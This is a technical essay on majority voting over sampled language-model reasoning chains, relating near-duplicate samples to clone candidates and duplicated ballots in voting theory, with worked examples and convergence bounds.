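# Near-duplicate samples in majority voting over language-model reasoning

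## Majority voting over sampled answers and the two meanings of cloning

Self-consistency means asking a language model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer. Most people call this majority voting. It requires no extra training and no second model to check the work, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) still counts it among the simplest and most widely used ways to apply more computation to a question.

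A model may write five solutions that differ by only a few words, and a plain majority vote counts them as five votes. It is hard to settle whether this distorts the result, partly because "cloning" can mean two different things in a vote. An option may appear on the ballot in several similar versions, which can split its support, or one ballot may be counted several times, which can inflate support for the option marked on it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) mentions a version of each problem in a single sentence, warning that correlated samples or unclear answer equivalence can turn extra votes into "a confident shared error".

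### How self-consistency works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt leads to the same text every time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws a token other than the most probable one. The probability of token $i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $z_i$ is its score and $T$ is the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. Lower temperatures therefore tend to give more similar samples.

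Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, often by showing it a few worked examples. A chain, for short, is one sampled piece of such reasoning together with the answer it ends in. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a procedure in three steps. Prompt the model with worked examples. Sample many chains from it, where earlier work had taken a single greedy one. Then discard the reasoning and return the most frequent final answer. If $a_i$ is the answer at the end of chain $i$, and there are $m$ chains, the winner is

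$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 if chain $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. A simple parser extracts the answers. For arithmetic it takes the first number after the words "The answer is", and for commonsense questions it takes the whole string that follows them.

This formula does not depend on the text of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe the step as marginalising over the reasoning paths, which means adding up the support for an answer across all the paths that lead to it. Two chains that reach 25 add two votes, whether they use different methods or nearly the same words.

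One of their examples shows the benefit they hoped for. The problem is to find the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and got 40. One sampled chain subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while another placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. Both sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25.

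A hard problem usually allows several ways of reaching its one correct answer, while mistakes can lead to many different wrong answers. Wang and colleagues therefore hypothesised that correct reasoning chains, even when diverse, agree on their final answer more than incorrect chains do. The argument for voting depends on this hypothesis about how errors are distributed, which the counting rule does not guarantee.

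For their main experiments they drew 40 chains independently for each question and averaged the results over ten runs. They set the temperature at 0.5 for UL2-20B and LaMDA-137B and at 0.7 for PaLM-540B and GPT-3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range now. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4% with the vote. The much weaker UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. These models are now several generations old, but their scores explain why the method spread so quickly.

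Two side experiments in the same work bear on near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues first weighted each chain by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, practically the same as with an unweighted vote, because the chains' adjusted probabilities were close together. They also generated the chains with beam search, which keeps only the highest-probability partial texts at each step. With ten chains from UL2-20B on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, voting accuracy was 21.2%, against 25.3% with ordinary sampling. They attributed the difference to the lower diversity of beam-search outputs, so the concern that voters might be too similar dates from the method's introduction.

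### The answer distribution

For a given question, model, prompt and temperature, a single chain has a fixed probability $p(a)$ of ending in each possible answer $a$. These probabilities form the answer distribution, and the answer with the highest probability is the most common answer, or mode.

A majority vote over sampled chains estimates the mode of the model's answer distribution. As the number of independent chains grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability $p(a)$, and the winner settles on the most probable answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) concludes that accuracy on a fixed question therefore tends to 1 if that answer is correct and to 0 if it is not.

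How quickly this happens depends on the gap $\gamma$ between the probability of the most common answer and that of the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with $k$ possible answers and $n$ independent draws, the vote returns the most common answer with probability at least

$$1 - (k-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2}.$$

Suppose there are three possible answers and a gap of 0.3. With 100 chains, the formula guarantees that the vote picks the model's most common answer at least about 97.8% of the time. With ten chains, the expression falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Small votes often do better than the bound guarantees, because it is cautious, but it does show that a vote over a few samples can fail to pick the most common answer even when that answer has a clear lead.

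"Majority voting" is a loose name for self-consistency, which is a plurality vote in which the answer with the most votes wins, even with less than half of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that a model that is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote on a question, provided its wrong answers scatter. If the remaining 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each has 7% and the correct answer wins. If 40 of those 70 points fall on a single wrong answer, that answer wins, and sampling more chains makes that result more certain.

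The same guide's claim that the method's accuracy rises steadily with more samples is too strong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* compares the expected accuracy of a 64-chain vote with that of a single chain on each problem, and finds that with small language models the vote does worse on most hard science problems.

The vote count also gives the agreement, which is the share of samples that give the winning answer. Wang and colleagues found that agreement rose and fell with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested reading low agreement as a sign of low confidence. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) explains that an uncertain model should scatter its answers, but that this reasoning fails when a model produces the same wrong answer on every sample. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) first checks whether the samples include a correct alternative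 to the winning answer, because only then could a better way of choosing among them correct the result. A wrong majority is a case where the winning answer is wrong but the correct one is among the samples.

### Copies of a candidate

A well-known weakness of plurality voting is that similar candidates can split the vote. In the classic account, *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. After a quick calculation, he also nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes, little more than a third of the total, while Michelle received 12 and Charlotte 11.

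Tideman's definition of clones refers to how voters rank the candidates. A set of two or more candidates, short of the whole field, is a set of clones if no voter places an outsider between any two of them or level with one of them. The voters may disagree about which clone is best, and about whether the whole group belongs at the top or the bottom, so long as the group stays together on every ballot. A voting rule is independent of clones if it meets two conditions:

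1. If the winner comes from the set of clones, taking one clone off the ballot still leaves a winner from the set; if the winner comes from outside, taking one off does not hand victory to a clone.
2. A candidate outside the set wins if and only if that candidate still wins after any clone leaves the ballot.

Adding or removing near-copies may change which copy wins, but it must not change whether the winner is one of the copies.

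*Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the failure of plurality with 100 voters, of whom 62 prefer *a* to *b* and 38 prefer *b* to *a*. With two candidates, *a* wins. When a clone of *a* is added, 28 of the 62 voters put *a* first and 34 put the clone first, while the other 38 still put *b* first. *b* then wins, although the same 62 voters still rank both *a* and its clone above *b*.

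Under other rules, a clone can help a candidate instead of hurting it. In the Borda count, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. In the original election, *a* gets 62 points and *b* gets 38. Suppose the supporters of *b* add a clone of *b* that every voter ranks immediately below it. The 62 voters now give *a* two points each and *b* one, and the 38 give *b* two points each and *a* none. The clone therefore makes *b* the winner, with 138 points to 124 for *a*.

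| Rule and candidates | *a* | Clone of *a* | *b* | Clone of *b* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, two candidates | 62 | – | 38 | – | *a* |
| Plurality, clone of *a* added | 28 | 34 | 38 | – | *b* |
| Borda, two candidates | 62 | – | 38 | – | *a* |
| Borda, clone of *b* added | 124 | – | 138 | 38 | *b* |

The Borda effect has no upper limit. If $P$ out of $N$ voters prefer *b*, then *a* starts with a lead of $N - 2P$ points. Each inferior clone of *b* gives *b* a point from every voter but gives *a* a point only from the $N - P$ voters who prefer *a*, so the lead shrinks by $P$ per clone. In the example, one clone turns a lead of 24 into a deficit of 14. Even a candidate with one supporter in a hundred would win after adding 99 clones. Whether cloning helps or hurts a candidate therefore depends on the counting rule.

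Some rules resist clones altogether. Under the single transferable vote, also known as instant-runoff voting when there is one seat, the candidate with the fewest first-place votes drops out, and those ballots pass to the next name on them. In the plurality example with a clone of *a*, nobody has more than half, so *a* drops out and its 28 votes pass to the clone, which then beats *b* by 62 to 38. This works in general because clones sit together on every ballot, so an eliminated clone's votes go to another clone for as long as one remains.

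Tideman's Ranked Pairs rule compares the candidates two at a time and accepts the results from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. Tideman showed that it was independent of clones except in a few cases involving ties, and Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, added a tie-breaking rule that makes it independent of clones in those cases too. The Schulze method, a later rule that also uses head-to-head comparisons, is also independent of clones.

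All of these rules need rankings, but a chain in ordinary self-consistency supplies only one answer. If that answer is eliminated, there is no second choice to transfer the vote to. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) reports that researchers have tried instant-runoff and Borda counting on sampled answers, with modest gains over plurality.

Berker and colleagues describe a cruder remedy that would work with any voting rule, which is to hold a primary within each set of clones and send only the winner to the general election. The drawback is that someone must identify the clones before the vote. For sampled answers, the counterpart of a primary is merging equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, before counting.

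Exact clones are rare in real elections with many voters. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, uses two measures of how close two candidates are to being clones: the share of voters who do not rank them side by side, and the average number of other candidates ranked between them. The two measures can differ sharply. Suppose nine of ten voters rank a pair side by side and the tenth ranks the other 98 candidates between them. The first measure is 0.1, which suggests the pair are nearly clones, but the second is 9.8.

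Guarantees for exact clones do not carry over to near-clones, as a three-candidate election shows. Suppose $k$ voters rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, another $k$ rank them *c*, *b*, *a*, and one voter ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*. All the clone-resistant rules above elect *a*. Candidates *a* and *b* are adjacent on every ballot but one, so if *a* withdraws, its near-clone *b* should win. Instead, *c* beats *b* by $k+1$ votes to $k$. Increasing $k$ brings *a* and *b* arbitrarily close to being clones, but *c* still wins when *a* withdraws.

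Delemazure then considers a weaker requirement, that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing whether the winner comes from the pair. With four or more candidates, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze all fail this as well, even when the pair is arbitrarily close to being exact clones. Across the real datasets, however, removing a near-clone changed the outcome less often the closer the pair was. None of 1,070 Scottish local elections contained an exact pair of clones, while 22 of 48 figure-skating competitions did.

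### Copies of a ballot

The second kind of copying duplicates votes rather than candidates. This can happen in online polls, where a person with several email accounts can vote several times. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting extra votes. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, note that even majority rule between two options is not false-name-proof. In the election above, if each of the 38 supporters of *b* votes twice, *b* wins by 76 to 62. Cloning a candidate in the plurality example also made *b* win, but it did so by splitting the 62 votes for *a*.

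Copying has this effect only when it is uneven. If all 100 voters vote twice, *a* still wins, 124 to 76, and agreement stays at 62%. Tideman uses the term homogeneity for the property that repeating the entire set of ballots any number of times leaves the winner unchanged. Plurality has this property because the winner depends only on the proportions. The electorate does look larger, however, and anyone who takes the 200 ballots for 200 separate judgements will trust the result more than they should.

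*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) considers rules under which no voter gains by casting the same ballot again or by staying at home. Under such a rule, adding an exact copy of a voter's ballot never changes the result. By the first requirement, that voter does not prefer the new result to the old one. By the second, whoever casts the copy, having the same preferences, does not prefer the old result to the new one. Since the rankings contain no ties, the two results must be the same. The result therefore depends only on which different ballots appear in the election, not on how many people cast each.

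In the 62 to 38 election, that leaves one ballot for *a* and one for *b*. The votes no longer favour either option, and Bonifacio and Fioravanti conclude that no deterministic rule can meet both requirements and also treat all the options alike. Random rules do little better. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, also bars extra ballots that differ from the first, and finds that the remaining even-handed rules either pick an option at random or draw two options and follow the voters only if they all prefer the same one. With two options, the best of these rules chooses the unanimous favourite if there is one and otherwise flips a coin. Wagman and Conitzer remark that it would flip a coin even if the vote were 100 to 1.

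They find a way out by putting a price on extra votes. If each additional vote costs its caster $c$, on a scale where victory is worth 1, then a rule can safely let the larger side win with probability

$$\min\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x_A - x_B)\},$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the votes for the larger and the smaller side and both sides have at least one vote. At a cost of 0.15, a lead of three votes to one gives the leader an 80% chance. As the electorate grows, the rule agrees with the true majority almost always, because close results become rare.

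This solution relies on a voter who weighs the gain from cheating against its drawbacks, and self-consistency has no such voter. Chains repeat because some texts are far more probable than others, or because of the way a program generated them. The impossibility results are still a useful warning, because a count that ignores every repeat discards the frequencies that make voting informative. Any correction for copied ballots therefore has to distinguish copies from separate votes that happen to agree.

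### Ten chains

An ordinary election fixes its candidates before anyone votes, whereas in self-consistency the candidates are the final answers of the sampled reasoning chains. Each chain therefore supplies both a ballot and a candidate, which is why people confuse copying a ballot with copying a candidate.

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) discusses using human preferences to compare AI responses, a setting where the two meanings of cloning are not confused. The responses are candidates and the people are voters. Anyone can copy a response and alter it slightly, which may produce a set of clones in Tideman's sense, and the theory of clones applies directly. When a model's own reasoning chains vote on an answer, however, two similar responses are primarily two similar ballots, and they affect the list of candidates only through their final answers.

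Two decisions therefore need separate treatment: whether two answers are the same candidate, and whether two chains count as two votes. Tideman's definition of clones gives little help with the first because it relies on full rankings. Tideman notes that these are generally unknown under plurality, so it is generally impossible to tell whether candidates are clones. Mathematical answers can be compared more directly by checking whether they are equal. On the second decision, chains with similar wording can still reach different answers, for example when two chains match almost word for word until one makes an arithmetic error in the last line.

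A small example makes the distinction concrete. Suppose a model answers one question in ten chains.

| Answer | Votes | The chains behind them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Five nearly identical, one different |
| B | 3 | Three different methods |
| C | 1 | One chain |

Self-consistency returns A, with an agreement of 60%. A happens to have a true majority, though a plurality would have been enough.

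The treatment of answers can change the result even when the ballots stay the same. If three of the six chains for A write the answer in a form that the parser fails to match with the other three, A splits into two candidates with three votes each, creating a three-way tie with B. This is the same problem as in Tideman's class election, and it does not depend on similarity between the chains.

With the original answers restored, the result depends on how the ballots are treated. If the five nearly identical chains count as a single vote, A has two votes, B has three and C has one, so B wins. If a program instead copies every chain once, A still wins, 12 to 6 to 2. If the count ignores repeats of an answer, as full immunity to copied ballots would require, each answer has one vote and there is no winner.

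The choice between A and B depends on whether the five similar chains should count as five votes, one, or something in between. That depends on how the chains were produced, which the table does not show. The model may have written them in five separate draws, each of which could have ended in B or C, or a program may have taken one chain and reworded it four times.

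## When equivalent answers split the vote

In the ten-chain example, answer A keeps its six votes only if the program counts them as the same answer. Suppose A is one half and appears as "1/2", "0.5" and "50%" in two chains each. A program that compares strings counts five candidates instead of three, and B wins with three votes to two for each form of A. Agreement also drops from 60% to 30%, so the model looks much less certain than it was.

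Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) show in *Cloning in Elections* that, under plurality, any candidate with at least one vote can finish at least joint first if its rivals split into enough clones. If the candidate has $t$ votes and a rival has $s$, the rival must split into at least $s/t$ clones, rounded up. Even C, with its single vote, would tie for first if the chains for A used six different forms and those for B used three. But clones hurt a candidate only when its voters spread across them. If all six chains write "1/2", it makes no difference that they could have written "0.5". String matching therefore favours answers with one natural form, such as whole numbers, over fractions, intervals and names.

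Splitting does not always make the result less accurate. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives the vote count for the question "Who is the author of Intensity?" Of 99 sampled answers, 47 were "stephen king", one was "steven king" and 42 were "dean koontz", which is correct. The one misspelling did not change the result, but if seven of the 48 votes for King had been misspelled, Koontz would have won by 42 to 41. Merging equivalent answers makes the count a better estimate of the model's most common answer, which may still be wrong.

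### Extraction, normalisation and symbolic checks

The first remedy is the parser, which extracts the final answer from the response. The second is normalisation, which rewrites superficial variants into one standard form. *TinyV* (2025) lists variants that rule-based checkers have wrongly treated as different, such as "f(x) = 2 x" and "f(x)=2x", or the same interval ending in "+∞" and in "∞". One checker in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) rejected a correct formula because the model had put it inside a box, a common way to mark a final answer.

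Most of this evidence comes from programs that grade a model's answers against a reference, often to compute the reward during training. Majority voting compares sampled answers with one another, but it requires the same test of whether two answers are equivalent.

A symbolic checker can show that 1/2 equals 0.5, which text normalisation cannot. It reads both strings as mathematical expressions and tests whether they have the same value, for example by checking that their difference simplifies to zero. To decide whether "50%" matches "0.5", the checker also needs the question. If the question asks for a probability, the two answers are the same. If it asks for a percentage, the right answer may be plain "50", and "0.5" would mean half of one per cent.

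Symbolic checkers also have trouble with multi-part answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* found that Math-Verify, a widely used open-source library, struggled with disjoint ranges and with problems that have several valid tuples. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns of similar trouble with non-standard formatting and multiple answers, although two other checkers it examined missed more true matches and accepted more false ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based checkers, including Hugging Face's, and also found correct responses marked wrong.

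*General-Reasoner* (2025) measured how often automatic checkers miss equivalent answers, using 50,000 answer pairs that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged to match. A rule-based checker built on Math-Verify recognized only 22.2% of the pairs as matching on average, while a model-based checker recognized 78.7%. Lists and free text caused the most missed matches. Even multiple-choice questions caused some, because a model may write out the text of an option instead of its letter.

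The figures suggest that rules designed for mathematics can fail badly in other subjects, but they do not establish that a vote loses three quarters of its matches. The sample covered many subjects besides mathematics, and Gemini's verdicts may be wrong. Each pair also compared a model's answer with a reference from another source, whereas chains from one model answering one prompt probably share a format more often.

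### Grouping programs and free text

When the answer is a program, comparing the text is almost useless, since two programmers rarely write the same code. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual, better method, in which a script runs every sampled program on the same inputs, groups the programs whose outputs match and picks one from the largest group. On ARCADE, a set of data-science coding tasks, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0% with greedy decoding to 29.8%, and looser rules for matching outputs raised it to 30.3%. However, identical outputs do not prove that two programs are equivalent. A program that squares a number and one that doubles it agree on the inputs 0 and 2, so a vote based on those inputs would merge them. Researchers often generate extra test inputs to separate such programs.

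Free text has no outputs to compare, and long answers are nearly all unique strings, so counting identical strings gives almost every candidate one vote. One option is to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts lie close together. But closeness is a poor test of equality. In the vote on the author of *Intensity*, Marina and colleagues measured each answer's squared distance from the vote-weighted average of all the answers. "stephen king" was at 0.310, "dean koontz" at 0.386 and "steven king" at 0.532, so the misspelling was farther from the average than a different author's name. They use this distance as one of five inputs to a trained ranking model, which is safer than merging every answer within some radius.

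Chen and colleagues tried a simpler approach, universal self-consistency, which puts all the sampled responses into one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one. It needs no parser and can handle answers that only partly overlap. In one of their examples, the answers are lists of names and no two lists are the same, but the model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others.

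With eight samples, universal self-consistency did about as well on mathematics as an ordinary vote. PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K with universal self-consistency and 90.4% with voting, compared with 85.7% with greedy decoding. An ordinary vote was impossible on TruthfulQA, which consists of open-ended questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. There, universal self-consistency raised the model's truthfulness score from 62.1 to 67.7.

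Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K fell when they went from eight samples to 16, which is odd for a method meant to imitate a vote. They suggest that the model handled the longer prompt poorly and counted imperfectly. These were 2023 models, so current ones may do better. The method also returns a choice without a vote count, so it gives no measure of agreement.

### Latent Self-Consistency

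In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2026) use embeddings trained to reflect the answer. They append six special tokens to each finished response and average the model's internal representations of those tokens to get the response's embedding. Training adjusts only the six tokens. It moves the embeddings of responses that reach the same answer closer together and pushes the others apart, so that the wording should matter less than the conclusion.

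The method then compares every pair of responses. Let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of responses $i$ and $j$, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction. With $N$ responses, the score of response $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} e^{S_{ij}/0.5},$$

and the response with the highest score wins. The exponential makes close matches count for much more than distant ones. Suppose that in the ten-chain example the similarity is 0.9 between chains with the same answer and 0.1 between all others. A chain for A then scores 3.90, one for B 2.29 and the chain for C 1.22.

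An optional step, Dynamic Top-K, first estimates the size of the largest group. For each $K$, it finds the response that is most similar, on average, to its $K$ nearest neighbours. This best average stays high until the group runs out of members, then falls. The method chooses the $K$ just before the largest fall and returns the response with the best average at that $K$. In the example, a chain for A has five close neighbours, the largest fall comes with the sixth, and A wins.

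Near-duplicates can make this step fail. Suppose the chains for A differ in wording and have a similarity of 0.8, while the three chains for B are almost copies, at 0.99. The best average falls from 0.99 to 0.80 when $K$ goes from 2 to 3, a larger drop than the later one from 0.80 to 0.68, so the method selects $K = 2$ and returns B. Without the extra step, A would still win by 3.29 to 2.56. The similarities are invented, but the example shows that comparing whole responses can let the wording of the reasoning affect the vote, whereas ordinary self-consistency ignores that wording.

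Oh and Lee tested three open models, using ten responses per question. The table gives average scores, in per cent, without Dynamic Top-K. Word overlap is an older method that scores responses by the words they share, weighted by probability.

| Model | Short answers: ordinary vote | Short: universal | Short: latent | Long answers: word overlap | Long: universal | Long: latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
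| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 77.6 |

On short answers, the latent method performs about as well as an ordinary vote, as one would expect if string matching already works well there. On long answers, it beats the other methods by less than a point for the two Llama models and does slightly worse than word overlap for Qwen. The gains are small, but the method adds less than 1% to the running time.

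It is much better than universal self-consistency at finding the largest group. On short answers, its chosen response belonged to that group 97.8% of the time, compared with 88.2% for universal self-consistency. On long answers, where GPT-4.1 decided which group was largest, the figures were 92.4% and 79.6%. Dynamic Top-K improved the match for all three models on MATH, a set of competition problems, but worsened it for all three on HumanEval's programming tasks.

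Universal self-consistency does worse here than in Chen and colleagues' experiments, probably in large part because of the model's ability. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B picked a member of the largest group 72.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a random choice. Its accuracy was 44.8%, compared with 52.5% for a vote. The 70B model came within half a percentage point of the vote's accuracy.

The special training also improves accuracy. When Oh and Lee replaced their embeddings with those of a standard sentence encoder, accuracy on MATH fell from 52.6% to 43.9%. Training that encoder on their data raised accuracy to 50.4%.

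### Merging too much

Looser matching repairs split votes, but it can also combine answers that are not equivalent. Suppose four chains answer 7, three answer 7.9 and three answer 8.2. With exact matching, 7 wins. If the program rounds to the nearest whole number, 8 wins with six votes, although no chain gave that answer. If 7 was correct, rounding has replaced a right answer with a wrong one and raised the agreement from 40% to 60%.

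Merging rival answers cannot defeat an answer with more than half the votes, because the rivals together have less than half. In the original ten-chain example, B and C combined would have four votes against A's six. Splitting, however, can defeat even a majority answer, as it did when A had 60% of the votes. Wrong mergers do the most harm when the leading answer has only a plurality, as often happens on hard questions.

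Model-based judges are particularly prone to this error. *Hybrid Reinforcement* reports that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, accepted sets of solutions that were only partly correct. If a question asks for every solution of $x^2 = 4$, a lenient judge might match "2 and −2" with both "2" and "−2", yet not match "2" with "−2". Such matches are not transitive, so the groups depend on the order in which the program compares answers. If it puts all three answers together, agreement reaches 100%, but the program may still return an incomplete answer as the group's representative.

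The *General-Reasoner* figures don't measure how common false mergers are. The sample contained only pairs that Gemini had accepted, so a checker that matched every pair would have scored 100%.

### Ranked ballots

Clone-resistant rules need rankings, which a model can produce when prompted. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) prompted models to end each response with a ranking, usually of four or five answers. They collected eight responses per question and counted the rankings in three ways: by instant runoff, by Borda count and by mean reciprocal rank, which gives an answer 1 point for a first place, ½ for a second, ⅓ for a third and so on.

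All three rules beat ordinary voting on average over six sets of questions. Llama 3 8B's average score rose from 68.0% to between 70.7% and 71.6%. GPT-4 Turbo gained at most half a point, from 86.9% to 87.4%. Ties also became less common in most cases. On CommonsenseQA, they fell from 5.1% of votes to 2.3% with mean reciprocal rank.

Some of the ranked method's improvement probably came from the new prompt rather than the counting rule. On WikiData, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions, the method did better than ordinary voting even with only one answer per ballot, when all three counting rules reduce to plurality.

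Of the three rules, only instant runoff is independent of clones. Under Borda, cloning an answer can change the winner even when that answer has no chance of winning. Elkind and colleagues give an example in which three voters rank four candidates *a*, *c*, *b*, *d* and a fourth ranks them *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*. Candidate *a* beats *c* by 9 points to 8. If three clones replace *b*, which had 4 points, *c* wins by 16 to 15.

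Under mean reciprocal rank, duplicates can hurt or help the answer they repeat. If 12 of 22 chains rank A above B and the other ten rank B above A, A wins by 17 points to 16. Now suppose every chain lists A as both "1/2" and "0.5", in adjacent places, and each form comes first equally often within both groups of chains. Each form then gets about 13.2 points, and B wins with 14. If the chains instead list B twice, with the second form always just below the first, B's first form keeps its 16 points while A drops to 15.3, so B wins.

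Instant runoff keeps clones from splitting the vote, but it doesn't ensure that the best clone wins. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* gives an example in which instant runoff elects one of two clones although nine of the 12 voters prefer the other. This is harmless if the clones are "1/2" and "0.5", but it matters if one is an exact value and the other a rough approximation.

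Instant runoff's protection also depends on every ballot listing all the clones together, and a chain that has written "1/2" probably won't list "0.5" as its second choice. In the ten-chain example, suppose every chain for A lists one form of one half and then B, and the chain for C also puts B second. C drops out first, giving B four votes. One of the three forms of A, each with two votes, drops out next, and its votes also go to B, which wins with six. If the chains for A had listed all three forms before B, their votes would have stayed with A, which would have won. Instant runoff therefore still needs a program to merge equivalent answers before the count.

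## What repeated answers do when samples are drawn independently

In the ten-chain example, after a program has merged equivalent answers, the five nearly identical chains for A should count as five votes if the model wrote each in a separate draw. The vote is meant to measure how often the model reaches each answer, and each of those draws reached A.

### Similar chains as separate draws

Independent sampling means drawing each chain afresh from the same model, prompt and settings, so that no draw affects another. *PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for dividing a sampling budget between questions, assumes that the chains for a given question are independent and follow one common distribution. The paper specifies that the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, is not fixed. A program that reused one seed for every chain would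 normally get the same text each time, so ten chains would contain no more information than one.

When chains are sampled independently, they resemble each other because some lines of reasoning are much more probable than others. Suppose the model reaches answer A by one line of reasoning half the time. On average, that line will appear in five of ten chains. Each of those five draws could have ended in B or C, so each adds evidence about how probable A is.

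Drawing balls from a bag works the same way if each ball goes back before the next draw. Five red balls in ten draws suggest that about half the balls are red. Throwing out four of the red results because they look alike would wrongly lower that estimate to one in six.

The share of chains ending in an answer therefore estimates that answer's probability. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) uses this estimate for yes-or-no prompts, where $k$ positive answers in $n$ calls give an estimated probability of $k/n$. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true probability $p$, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If A's true probability is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten chains and 0.05 with 100.

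Independent draws can still agree on a wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that turning on a model's reasoning mode made two independently drawn wrong answers more likely to match.

### How quickly the vote settles

The vote converges to the most common answer because that answer eventually takes a permanent lead over each rival. Its lead over a rival is the sum of the chains' scores, where a chain scores 1 if it ends in the most common answer, −1 if it ends in the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score per chain is the difference between the two answers' probabilities, which is at least the gap $\gamma$ between the most common answer and the runner-up. By the law of large numbers, the average score approaches its expected value as the number of chains grows, so the lead eventually becomes positive and stays positive.

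Hoeffding's inequality shows how fast this happens. It limits how often an average of independent, bounded quantities strays far from its expected value. After $n$ chains, the chance that the most probable answer is tied with or behind a given rival is at most $e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$. Adding up these chances for all $k-1$ rivals gives the bound from *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, a probability of at least $1-(k-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$ that the most probable answer wins the vote.

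Suppose A, B and C have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, matching the vote shares in the example. With three answers, a gap of 0.3 and 64 chains, the lower bound on the probability that A wins is about 0.89, and the actual probability is above 0.99. With only ten chains, A still wins outright about 80% of the time and ties for first place about 8% of the time. The result in the example was therefore likely, but B could easily have tied or beaten A in another ten chains.

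The bound becomes very weak when there are many possible answers. An earlier proof in *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) multiplies the error term by the number of all possible answers up to a maximum length, which is astronomically large for free text. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by grouping the improbable answers together. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two most common answers, they show that for large $n$ the chance of missing the most common answer shrinks roughly like

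$$e^{-n(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2}$$

or faster. They call the expression $(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2$ the margin. For A and B it is 0.051, only slightly better than the 0.045 from Hoeffding's inequality. The improvement is much larger when the answers are scattered. If the top two answers have probabilities of 10% and 5%, the margin is 0.0086, nearly seven times the Hoeffding figure of 0.00125. A vote can therefore settle fairly quickly even when no answer comes close to a majority.

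### What removing near-duplicates does

In the ten-chain example, B beats A by three votes to two if a program keeps only one of the five nearly identical chains. The six remaining chains are no longer a random sample of the model's answers, because the program chose them by comparing their texts.

To see what the new count estimates, suppose the model has six distinct lines of reasoning for this question. One leads to A with probability 0.5 and another leads to A with probability 0.1. Three lines lead to B and one leads to C, each with probability 0.1. If $q_r$ is the probability of line $r$, the expected number of different lines for answer $a$ among $n$ draws is

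$$\sum_{r \text{ leading to } a} \left(1-(1-q_r)^n\right).$$

| Answer | Probability | Expected distinct lines in 10 draws | In 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.95 | 3.00 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

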